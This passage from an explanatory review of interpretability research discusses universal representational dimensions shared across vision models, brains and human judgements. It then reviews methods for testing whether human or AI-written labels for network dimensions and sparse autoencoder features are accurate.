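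Each model processed 22,248 photographs, 12 for each of the 1,854 THINGS objects. The researchers took the activations of the second-to-last layer, computed similarities with the RBF kernel and fitted 50 dimensions per model, or 8,100 in total. They chose the kernel's width separately for each model to balance reconstruction accuracy against stability. A wider kernel makes all images more similar, so 50 dimensions can reconstruct the similarities more easily, but the dimensions vary more across random starts.

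They then computed how universal each dimension is:

1. They paired the dimensions of two models one-to-one and took the squared cosine s between the loadings of each pair.
2. They shuffled the images of the second model, repeated the matching, and did this 1,000 times. The value a that only 5% of these chance matches exceeded became the dimension's threshold.
3. They converted the squared cosine to (s − a)/(1 − a), counting negative results as zero.
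4. They averaged the result over the other 161 models.

For example, if a is 0.1 and s is 0.55, the adjusted score is 0.5. The shuffling corrects for the high cosines between unrelated non-negative columns.

Using best matches instead of one-to-one pairs would have barely changed the universality scores. The resulting scores correlate at 0.978 with the published ones, although 43% of the dimensions in the second model would never be a best match.

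#### The ceiling

Five fits of the same model from different starts don't agree perfectly, so different models shouldn't be expected to either. Mahner and colleagues applied the same score to repeated fits and got a median of 0.84, with individual dimensions ranging from 0.23 to 0.995. The average universality across models was 0.196, less than a quarter of that median. A score of about 0.2 could mean that a dimension has a near-perfect counterpart in a fifth of the models, or a loose one, with a cosine of 0.45 or somewhat more, in all of them.

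Mahner and colleagues acknowledge that the ceiling is generous because it varies only the factorisation's starting point. They also chose the kernel width partly because it gave stable results across the same five starting points. A stricter ceiling would include networks retrained from new random weights.

In an earlier study, *Universal Dimensions of Visual Representation*, Chen and Bonner (2024) trained 20 copies of one network that differed only in their initial weights. They measured how well the other copies' activations could predict each principal component of a given copy. The scores ranged from 0 to 1, but most were close to 0. Many of these components probably carry little variance, so the result doesn't set a ceiling for 50 NMF dimensions. But it suggests that some of what looks specific to a model in the larger comparison is specific to one training run.

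#### Noise, pixels and untrained networks

| Dimensions from | Compared with | Mean universality |
|---|---|---|
| Trained models | Trained models | 0.196 |
| Random noise | Trained models | 0.030 |
| Pixels of the photographs | Trained models | 0.031 |
| Untrained networks | Trained models | 0.047 |
| Untrained networks | Untrained networks | 0.223 |

Random noise scores slightly above zero because 5% of chance matches exceed the threshold. The pixels score no higher than noise, so the models' shared dimensions are not simply the strongest patterns in the photographs.

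The last two rows come from 79 architectures with random weights. Their dimensions had little in common with those of trained models but agreed with one another about as well as trained models' dimensions do. Untrained networks can share dimensions because they process the same photographs in broadly similar ways, so a high universality score is not by itself evidence of learning. The evidence of learning is the low score between untrained and trained networks, which shows that training replaces one set of shared dimensions with another.

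### Which dimensions people could interpret

Many of the 8,100 dimensions are near-duplicates, so Mahner and colleagues grouped them into 1,059 clusters and chose one representative dimension from each for people to inspect. Online workers saw the 64 highest-scoring photographs for each representative, with no more than one per object category, and decided whether they shared a concept ("semantic"), a visual property such as colour or shape ("visual"), both or neither. After an attention check, 432 of the 570 participants remained.

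The majority verdict was "neither" for 78% of the dimensions at the low end of the universality scale, but for only 4% at the high end. One dimension whose grid the models described as prepared food had a universality of 0.30. Another described as green plants had 0.29, one described as round, dial-like objects had 0.15, and one with no apparent theme had 0.01.

The workers agreed most often on "neither". When the researchers randomly split each dimension's workers into two halves, the halves reached the same majority verdict 57% of the time on average. The median was 77% for dimensions labelled "neither", 43% for "semantic" and 35% for "both". So the distinction between interpretable and uninterpretable dimensions is more reliable than the distinctions among kinds of interpretable dimension.

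Clustering gives a dimension that many models share a single representative, while each rare dimension may get its own. The 1,059 ratings therefore overstate how common uninterpretable dimensions are in a typical model, but they don't overstate how the ratings change with universality. Allowing only one photograph per category also makes narrow dimensions harder to interpret. A dimension that responded only to pianos would be shown as one piano and 63 other things, and a reasonable person would answer "neither".

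#### Checks without human raters

THINGS has 12 photographs of each object, so it can be used to test, without labels, whether a dimension represents a kind of object. If it does, all 12 photographs of an object should have similar loadings. For the most universal tenth of the dimensions, about 78% of the variance in loadings was between object categories. For the least universal tenth, about 71% was within categories.

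Mahner and colleagues also tried to predict each dimension's loadings from the meanings of the object names, and separately from simple image statistics such as brightness, colour and edges. A dimension's universality correlated at 0.62 to 0.68 with how well the meanings predicted its loadings, depending on how the researchers encoded the meanings, and at about zero with how well the image statistics did. The link between universality and kinds of objects therefore doesn't depend on how the workers interpreted the image grids.

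Language models worked less well as a substitute. Three of them described the grids and two scored the descriptions, but the resulting labels matched the human majority for only 52% of the dimensions.

#### Earlier layers

One would most expect to find categories in a classifier's second-to-last layer, so the researchers repeated the analysis at three earlier depths and collected labels for 2,098 more dimensions.

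| | Early | Middle | Late | Second-to-last |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Correlation of universality with votes for "semantic" or "both" | 0.26 | 0.31 | 0.48 | 0.61 |
| Correlation of universality with votes for any shared property | 0.46 | 0.49 | 0.55 | 0.55 |

Shared dimensions were easier to interpret at every depth. People could often recognise those in the early layers, but seldom as kinds of objects. Workers called only 3% of the early-layer dimensions semantic and 14% mixed. The finding that models converge on concepts therefore applies mainly to their later layers.

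### Universal dimensions are not the most important ones

Shared, nameable dimensions did not tend to account for more of a model's similarities than other dimensions did. Mahner and colleagues measured each dimension's importance by removing it from WWᵀ and recording how much less of the variance in S the remaining dimensions explained. The correlation between universality and importance was 0.01 over all 8,100 dimensions, and the median correlation within single models was 0.08.

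By this measure, a dimension is important if many images load on it strongly, whatever those images have in common. At a minimum of the fitting error, removing dimension k raises the squared error by exactly ‖wₖ‖⁴, where wₖ is its column of loadings. In the dog-and-car example, the animal column (2, 1, 0, 2) has a squared length of 9 and the car column (0, 0, 1, 1) has a squared length of 2, so removing them adds 81 and 4 to the error, respectively.

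A researcher who studies only the dimensions that people can name will mostly study universal ones, and has no reason to think that these explain more than a proportionate share of the model's similarities. Setting aside half of the dimensions as uninterpretable may discard roughly half of what the dimensions explain. Two photographs could be close together in the model for a reason that no named dimension captures. This affects any argument that uses familiar-looking named dimensions as evidence that a model represents images as people do.

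The correlation doesn't quite establish this, because it concerns universality, not nameability. The two are related but far from identical. A direct test would compare the workers' verdicts with importance. Importance for the similarity matrix also differs from importance for the model's output, as the experiments with FACE showed.

Some of the uninterpretable dimensions may also be artefacts of the factorisation. A dimension that changes with the random start will seldom have counterparts in other models, and it may be hard to name because it mixes several things. The variance it carries is real, but another set of dimensions might divide that variance into parts that people could name. Comparing the workers' verdicts on stable and unstable dimensions would help distinguish this explanation from the more interesting one, that models use properties people have no words for.

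Which dimensions are important also depends on the purpose. Chen and Bonner found that reducing a network to fewer than ten of its most universal dimensions had little effect on its similarity to the human brain. A few shared dimensions may be enough to model visual cortex but far too few to show how the network itself organises pictures.

### Architecture, task and training data

Mahner and colleagues conclude that no single design choice accounts for universality. Neither a model's size nor its accuracy on ImageNet had a reliable relationship with its average score. They also compared groups of models that differed mainly in one respect:

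| What differed | Models | Size of the effect | Corrected p |
|---|---|---|---|
| Architecture | 64 ImageNet classifiers | ω² = 0.07 | 0.33 |
| Training task | 23 Taskonomy networks | ω² = 0.60 | below 0.001 |
| Type of self-supervised learning | 10 ResNet-50 networks | g = 1.76 | 0.065 |
| Learning from pictures, from pictures with text, or both | 9 transformers | ω² = 0.38 | 0.43 |
| ImageNet with 1,000 or 21,000 classes | 12 models | g = −0.18 | above 0.99 |

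Here ω² estimates what share of the variation between models the factor explains, and g is the difference between two groups, measured in standard deviations.

The evidence against an effect is strongest for architecture and for the size of ImageNet. The table shows a large and significant effect of training task. The Taskonomy networks share an architecture and training images but learned different tasks. Those trained to recognise objects and scenes had the most universal dimensions, and those trained on tasks such as removing noise had the least universal ones. Two other comparisons of training objectives also gave large estimates, but their groups were so small that only a very large effect would have been significant.

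Training data can also matter when the datasets differ enough. Four networks with the same architecture and objective scored 0.056 after training on faces alone, 0.086 on scenes, and 0.102 and 0.106 on two collections of varied objects. The face collection was larger than ImageNet, so a shortage of images doesn't explain its low score.

Another result also suggests that architecture and objective influence the scores. Seven CLIP models that differed only in their training data had more similar scores than seven models drawn at random (p = 0.009), so the spread was smaller when architecture and objective were held constant. Mahner and colleagues use the same result to argue that the choice of data matters little.

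These results fit the narrower conclusion that the usual ways of training a general-purpose vision model lead to similar amounts of shared structure, while specialised tasks and narrow data lead to less. The score favours general-purpose models because it measures resemblance to the other models in the set, many of which learned from ImageNet. Rankings stayed almost the same when the researchers kept a random fifth of the models, but a random fifth contains a similar mix of models. A collection of mostly face-recognition networks might produce a different list of universal dimensions.

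### Monkeys and people

If shared dimensions reflect the visual world and not just how the models were built, they should also appear in brains and behaviour. Mahner and colleagues tested this with recordings from inferior temporal (IT) cortex, a late stage of visual processing, in two macaques that had seen the same 22,248 photographs. For each model, they trained a regression to predict activity at 298 recording sites from the 50 dimensions. They also used the dimensions to predict 4.6 million human odd-one-out choices, without training on those choices.

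Models with more universal dimensions predicted both the recordings and the human choices more accurately. The correlation between a model's average universality and its accuracy was 0.74 for the recordings and 0.76 for the human choices. Within each model, the more universal half of the dimensions also predicted better than the other half. For the human choices, the more universal half was right 42% of the time and the other half 37%, compared with 33% for guessing.

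The comparison within models is more convincing than the one between them. The Taskonomy networks all have low universality, and if they also predict brains and people badly, they could produce much of the correlation between models on their own. Splitting the dimensions of a single model avoids this problem.

The more an untrained network's dimensions resembled those of other untrained networks, the better they predicted human choices (r = 0.67), though their average accuracy was only 35%. There was no such relationship with the macaque recordings (r = 0.06). Similarly, Chen and Bonner had found with human fMRI that the dimensions shared by untrained networks resembled brain activity much less than those shared by trained networks. Shared structure that comes only from the photographs and the architecture can therefore explain a little of human behaviour, but it does not account for the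 match with the brain.

Extra training on human similarity judgements also made the models' dimensions more universal. The universality score rose in eight of nine models, and the average rose from 0.203 to 0.258. The reference models had not received this training, so these models did not score higher merely by becoming more like one another. The nine models also predicted the macaque recordings better, although the training used no monkey data.

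The simplest explanation for these links is that models, monkeys and people separate the same kinds of objects. Mahner and colleagues argue that more is involved, because the correlations remained after they adjusted for how consistently each model's dimensions followed object categories. The correlation with the macaque recordings hardly changed, at 0.76, while the one with human choices fell to 0.58. However, they adjusted only for each model's average consistency, which doesn't remove category information from the dimensions. Within single categories, universality was no higher than with shuffled images, but 12 photographs per category are too few to tell whether models also share dimensions that distinguish one dog from another.

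## Tests of whether a label describes the dimension or the labeller

Online workers found a theme in nearly all of the dimensions that the 162 vision models shared most widely. But people can also see a theme that has little to do with the network or brain that produced the data. Researchers have tried to tell whether labels from people and language models describe the dimension or reflect the labeller.

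### How a label can come from somewhere else

The choice of inputs limits which themes can appear. Dima, Hebart and Isik (2023), in *A data-driven investigation of human action representations*, had people arrange short videos of everyday actions by similarity and applied sparse NMF to the results. A "driving" dimension appeared with a set of 152 videos, eight of them of driving, but not with a second set of 65 that included few of driving. In further fits, the number of dimensions depended more on the variety of actions than on the number of videos. However, some dimensions differed from the 18 categories used to choose the videos. For example, "eating" also covered preparing food, and "work" split into office work and chores.

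The constraints of a factorisation can also favour dimensions that people already have words for. Suppose a network represents temperature on one axis, with positive values for hot things and negative values for cold ones. Semi-NMF, which needs separate dimensions for opposite patterns, will split this axis into "hot" and "cold". Both are easy to name because English has a word for each, but the split comes from the method.

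Researchers then choose which rank, run and dimensions to present. The paper on AlphaZero's 720 factors describes four kinds of factor that its authors could interpret. Such a selection is reasonable for illustrating a method, but it gives little evidence of how interpretable a typical factor is.

Selke and Balke argue that hindsight bias, the tendency to find a result obvious once one knows it, lets people name almost any dimension. They recommend collecting descriptions of the items before anyone sees a dimension. In their work on film ratings, they took genres from the Internet Movie Database and tested whether a classifier could predict a film's genre from its position in the factorisation. This rules out labels such as "NOT Monty Python", which isn't a genre. But a list made in advance may lack the right word for a dimension.

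### A label that fits everything the labeller saw

Suppose a dimension is fitted to 1,854 objects, of which 180 are animals. It responds to 300 of the objects, and the 20 with the highest loadings are all animals.

| | Objects | Animals among them |
|---|---|---|
| Shown to the labeller | 20 | 20 |
| All objects with a response | 300 | 90 |
| Objects without a response | 1,554 | 90 |

The label "animal" is right for all the objects that the labeller saw, but for only 30% of the objects to which the dimension responds. The dimension also responds to only 50% of the animals. VGG-16's "animal" dimension had both faults, since it scored high for cages and low for some animals.

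The label still carries some information, since animals are about three times as common among the responses as in the whole collection. Its score depends on which active objects the test includes. Suppose a scorer who knows only the label predicts that the animals, and only the animals, activate the dimension. If the active test objects are the top 20, the scorer gets all of them right, along with 94% of the inactive objects, for an average of 97%. If they come from the full range of responses, the scorer gets only 30% of them right and the average falls to 62%, compared with 50% for guessing.

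### Finding the intruder

A test can keep out the labeller's vocabulary by not asking for a label. Chang, Boyd-Graber and colleagues (2009), in *Reading Tea Leaves*, did this for topic models, which are closely related to NMF and describe each document as a mixture of topics and each topic as a set of word probabilities. Workers saw the five most probable words of a topic mixed with an intruder, and had to pick the word that didn't belong. In a set such as dog, cat, horse, apple, pig and cow, most people pick "apple". The intruder was improbable in that topic but probable in another, so it did not stand out just because it was rare.

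Chang and colleagues fitted three kinds of topic model to articles from the *New York Times* and Wikipedia, with 50, 100 or 150 topics, and had eight workers judge each set of words. One topic contained "committee", "legislation", "proposal", "republican" and "taxis". Seven of the eight workers chose "taxis" as the intruder, although the model had put it in the topic.

The correlated topic model usually predicted unseen documents best, but it got the lowest scores from people. Chang and colleagues suggest this may be partly because its topics overlap, so an intruder can come from a closely related topic. Even so, fitting the data well did not guarantee topics that made sense to people.

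The intruder test measures whether the top of the list is coherent. The invented animal dimension would pass it easily, because any object that isn't an animal would stand out among its top 20.

People can also pass some forced-choice tests by elimination. In one common design, they see images that activate a unit strongly and others that activate it weakly, then choose which of two new images activates it strongly. Colin, Goetschalckx and colleagues (2026), in *Capability ≠ Interpretability*, replaced the strong examples with images from the middle of the ranking, which carried almost no information. Participants should have scored 50%, but they scored 60.0% for ResNet-50 and 53.6% for ViT-B/32. An earlier study had rated ResNet-50 more interpretable, at 83% against 80%. Subtracting these baselines leaves 23 points for ResNet-50 and about 26 for ViT-B/32, which reverses the order.

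### Agreement, confidence and truth

Dima and colleagues tested separately whether the videos on a dimension seemed to belong together and whether people agreed on a name for it. In one experiment, people looked for the odd one out among seven videos with high loadings on a dimension and one with a low loading. They were right 80% of the time for the larger of two video sets and 61% for the smaller, compared with 12.5% for guessing. In another experiment, people saw the eight highest and eight lowest videos on each dimension and wrote up to three labels. On average, 50% of people agreed on the top label for the larger set and 34% for the smaller. Labels with similar meanings counted as agreement.

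The two kinds of percentage are on different scales, so the gap between them has no exact meaning. But people can evidently see that videos belong together even when they describe the reason differently, so low agreement on a label is only weak evidence that a dimension is incoherent.

High agreement is also weak evidence that a label is true. Ten people who see only the top 20 objects of the invented dimension will probably all write "animal", a label that doesn't fit the dimension's other responses. Adding labellers reduces the effect of one person's odd reading of the pictures, but it doesn't correct for a misleading selection of pictures.

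A labeller's confidence is no better a guide to whether a label describes the dimension. In their main study, Colin and colleagues tested sparse autoencoder features from six vision transformers and analysed the answers of 377 participants. Participants saw nine images that strongly activate a feature, heat maps of where it is active, and a synthetic image that maximises its activation. Some then clicked where they expected the feature to be active in a new image. Others described the feature in their own words and rated their confidence from 1 to 5.

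| Model | Pointing (chance 50) | Fit of description to images (chance 0.19) | Agreement between descriptions | Confidence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ViT-S, supervised | 80.3 | 0.274 | 0.493 | 3.43 |
| ViT-B, supervised | 86 | 0.273 | 0.519 | 3.61 |
| DINOv2 | 71 | 0.259 | 0.433 | 3.68 |
| DINOv3 | 79.6 | 0.260 | 0.458 | 3.41 |
| CLIP | 79.7 | 0.266 | 0.440 | 3.51 |
| SigLIP | 71.4 | 0.253 | 0.443 | 3.38 |

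People were most confident about DINOv2, but it came last in pointing and agreement and second to last in how well the descriptions fitted. The four general-purpose models were all less interpretable than the supervised ViT-B, a network of similar size trained on category labels.

Even the better scores don't establish that the descriptions are true. CLIP measured how well the descriptions fit crops from the same nine images that participants had just seen, which corresponds to the 100% in the animal example. The pointing task used new pictures, but only ones in which the feature mattered to the classification. It therefore tested whether people know where a feature is active, but not whether they would expect a response in pictures that produce none.

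#### Seeing a suggestion first

Labellers who see a suggested theme before the evidence no longer judge the evidence independently. *DECODE* (Kim, Lee and colleagues, 2026) presents a tool with which experts check the labels that three language models wrote for features of Gemma 2 9B. One of the three experts who tried it read the models' shared themes before looking at the examples. For one feature, the theme was "missing". The expert searched the examples for it, found few matches and rejected the labels, but accepted the labels after noticing paraphrases such as "citation omitted".

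The same expert reversed two more judgements in this way. The two experts who first formed their own idea from the examples showed no such pattern. Three people and three reversals are too few to establish how common the effect is. The suggestion led the expert to search too literally and reject a good label, not to accept a bad one.

Kim and colleagues recommend looking at the evidence first and warn that agreement among language models may reflect shared biases. They also found that automatic scores were worse than experts at detecting features without a coherent pattern. In a reference set of 233 features, which one team member had labelled with help from a language model, fixed thresholds on the scores passed 58% of the features without a coherent pattern as well explained. The experts correctly identified 67% to 87% of these features.

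### A neuron whose theme changed with the dataset

In 2021, researchers at Google showed how much a label can depend on the inputs. Bolukbasi, Pearce and colleagues (2021), in *An Interpretability Illusion for BERT*, studied BERT, a language model from 2018. They ran 624,712 sentences from four collections through it and looked at the ten sentences in each collection that activated a given neuron most. These are the themes that the top sentences for neuron 221 suggest in three of the collections:

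| Collection | Apparent theme |
|---|---|
| Questions from the website Quora | The meaning of songs |
| Passages from Wikipedia | Events on a particular date |
| Novels | A character taking an object out of something |

Any of these themes would have made a convincing label if the researchers had used only one collection. The neurons they examined averaged 2.5 different themes each across the four collections.

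Two annotators looked for a pattern in each set of ten sentences without knowing whether the sentences were top-scoring or random.

| Sentences shown | Sets examined | Both annotators found a pattern |
|---|---|---|
| Highest on a neuron | 25 | 80% |
| Highest on a random direction | 33 | 82% |
| Chosen at random | 29 | 14% |

The annotators found few patterns in random sentences, so they were not seeing patterns everywhere. But they found patterns as often for random directions as for neurons, so a theme among a neuron's top sentences was no evidence that BERT used that neuron to represent it. Bolukbasi and colleagues attribute this to BERT placing similar sentences close together, so that the far end of almost any direction reaches into some cluster of them. The four collections occupy different regions, so the far end of a direction lands in a different cluster in each collection.

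They did find some directions that kept their meaning. For a small share of neuron-word pairs, the word became steadily more or less frequent as the neuron's activation rose, in all four collections. These trends span the whole range of activations, so the ten top sentences are a poor way to find them.

Annotators also differed in how readily they saw patterns. One reported 0.56 patterns per set of sentences and another 1.6. Even the 14% rate for random sentences matters when researchers choose what to publish. If a fit had 50 meaningless dimensions, each with a 14% chance of looking coherent, about seven would seem worth showing. Among ten such fits, the one with the most coherent-looking dimensions would have about eleven.

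### Plausible labels for networks that have learned nothing

The random directions in BERT still belonged to a trained network. In *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers*, Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025) randomised the network itself. They replaced the weights of Pythia language models (70 million to 6.9 billion parameters) with random numbers of the same mean and variance, then trained sparse autoencoders on the activations. Llama 3.1 70B described 100 features from each autoencoder. It also scored each description by using it to judge whether the tokens marked in a text were the ones that activate the feature.

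The average scores for trained and randomised networks were often similar, especially for the larger models. As a further control, Heap and colleagues gave the trained network new random noise for every token, so that a word no longer had a consistent representation. The scores then fell to near chance, so the scoring method does not give high scores to every description.

Some of the labels for random networks sound like abstract concepts. In a randomised Pythia, one feature was active on "Stark" in "Starkville", "Stark Raving Solutions" and "Tony Stark". Llama described it as nouns for people or entities that possess something or have authority over it. In a Pythia with its initial random weights, Llama's description of a feature for the word "trainers" began with people who train others, although the top three examples were about tennis coaches, medical simulators and Asics shoes. The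 ideas of authority and coaching must have come from Llama, because the networks had learned nothing.

Labels for features in a random network can score highly because the network still gives the same word a similar representation each time. A sparse autoencoder can then find features for single words, which are easy to describe. One feature in an untrained Pythia was active on "papers" and was correctly described that way, but the description is no evidence of anything the network learned.

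Heap and colleagues don't conclude that the features of trained networks are meaningless. In the trained model they found features that were active on many different words and still matched their descriptions, which they did not see in the randomised ones. An average score hides this difference. (Stability across seeds did separate a trained GPT-2 from a random one.)

*The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025), whose title refers to a brain scan in which a dead fish appeared to respond to photographs, turns the comparison into a significance test. One applies the same method to B randomised networks and computes

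p = (1 + number of randomised networks that score at least as high) / (B + 1).

If the trained network scores higher than all of 19 randomised ones, p is 0.05. The test can use any score, but random networks will do well on one that rewards correct descriptions of single words. They may not do well on a score for features that span many words.

### The same meaning in another alphabet

A label can also be accurate only for the language of the examples the labeller read. Serbian uses both the Latin and Cyrillic alphabets, and a fixed rule converts one into the other. Karne (2026), in *How Far Do Auto-Interpretation Labels Generalize*, used this to change how a sentence looks without changing its language, wording or meaning.

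Karne took 300 sentences in English, Russian and both forms of Serbian, along with paraphrases that native speakers had checked. The test covered features of Gemma 3 27B that were active on both an English sentence and a Russian paraphrase of it, and whose labels described content. If such a feature tracks the content, it should also be active on the other versions. These are the shares of cases in which it was not:

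| Layer | English paraphrase | Russian original | Serbian, Latin | Serbian, Cyrillic |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 16 | 14.8% | 16.6% | 20.8% | 21.3% |
| 31 | 9.2% | 13.7% | 20.4% | 22.6% |
| 40 | 9.1% | 15.6% | 22.2% | 25.9% |
| 53 | 7.3% | 15.4% | 25.6% | 34.6% |

At layer 53, features failed to activate on Serbian text about four times as often as on reworded English, and on Cyrillic script 1.35 times as often as on Latin script. For example, a feature labelled "Olympic athletes" was active on every version of a sentence about a visually impaired Polish skier except the one in Serbian Cyrillic.

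Karne selected features that were active on English and Russian, which probably exaggerates the difference between Serbian and English somewhat but does not affect the comparison between the two alphabets. Karne suggests that the features work best on the forms of text the model saw most often in training, and Serbian Cyrillic is rare on the web.

A second labelling model gave almost the same ratio between the alphabets, 1.36. The misses were also about as common when Karne included features with labels that were not about content. So the limitation is in the features, and a better labeller given the same examples would not remove it. The labels don't state a feature's range, as "Olympic athletes, mostly in English and Russian" would. Someone who used a feature labelled "deception" to monitor a model would need to know its range.

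### Treating a label as a hypothesis

Labels often begin as guesses, and the best defence of labelling is that guesses can be tested. Leavitt and Morcos (2020), in *Towards falsifiable interpretability research*, criticise the field's reliance on intuition but encourage researchers to use intuitions as a starting point for hypotheses that a test could refute. On this view, someone can come up with the label "animal" by looking at 20 pictures, as long as it predicts the response to the next one. The label "food" for a dimension of visual cortex also came from looking at top-scoring photographs, and it was specific enough for later experiments to show where it fails.

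I​t is a good reply, provided that the test includes cases in which the label could be wrong. Different tests cover different errors:

| Test | Error it can catch | Error it can miss |
|---|---|---|
| New inputs from the full range of loadings | The label fits only the top of the list | The dimension ignores many inputs that fit the label |
| Inactive inputs that fit the label, including rewordings and translations | The label is too broad | The dimension also responds to unrelated things |
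| The same method on randomised networks | The theme needs no learning to appear | The label is wrong for one particular dimension |
| Independent labellers | One labeller's habits, or the effect of a suggestion | A theme that the examples suggest to everyone |
| Interventions | The label fits the inputs but not the dimension's effects | Other directions would have the same effects |

*Massive Activations Confound Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) combines several of these precautions. It uses one set of articles for writing descriptions and another for testing them. The labeller receives up to ten top-activating examples and five from each quarter of the feature's nonzero activations. A different language model then scores the description on up to 50 active examples from all four quarters and 50 random inactive ones.

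For the invented dimension, such a labeller would probably not have chosen "animal". Below the top 20, only 70 of the 280 objects with a response are animals, so five of those objects would typically include just one or two animals.

The random inactive examples are less useful. Fifty of them would include about three animals, so the score would barely reflect that the dimension ignores half of all animals. The paper therefore adds harder examples, in which the feature is inactive but another with a similar pattern is active. An expert using DECODE needed such a comparison to notice an exception in one feature, which was active on words that begin with "sta", such as "station" and "Stanford", but not on "state". "State" had its own feature, and each feature looked fine alone.

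Comparing neighbours also helps with a problem that *Descriptive Collision in Sparse Autoencoder Auto-Interpretability* (2026) points out. A description that adequately fits one feature can fit many others equally well. If one dimension responds to farm animals and another to pets, "animal" is true of both but doesn't distinguish them.

Interventions test whether a feature influences the model's behaviour, which the other methods do not. *When the Coffee Feature Activates on Coffins* (2026) notes that the usual labels for sparse autoencoder features are based entirely on when a feature is active, so they do not guarantee anything about its influence. Amplifying GPT-2's weekday neurons had effects that differed between days, as expected from the labels.

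A successful intervention also needs a baseline. In *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026) trained sparse autoencoders with some parts held at or near their random starting values. On language models, these scored 0.87 for their descriptions and 0.73 for targeted edits of the model's behaviour, compared with 0.90 and 0.72 for ordinary sparse autoencoders.

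In one version, every pattern had to keep a cosine similarity of at least 0.8 with its random start. Up to 36% of each pattern's squared length could still be learned, so these patterns are not purely random. But the result shows that good descriptions and successful edits don't establish that training found the right directions. Korznikov and colleagues suggest running the constrained versions as a routine check.

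A label can pass every test in the table even when its dimension is not a natural unit of the system. In the network with one temperature axis, new hot objects would activate the "hot" dimension and new cold objects the "cold" one, in any language, and adding either pattern would have the expected effect. A researcher would discover the single axis only by comparing the two patterns and noticing that they point in exactly opposite directions.
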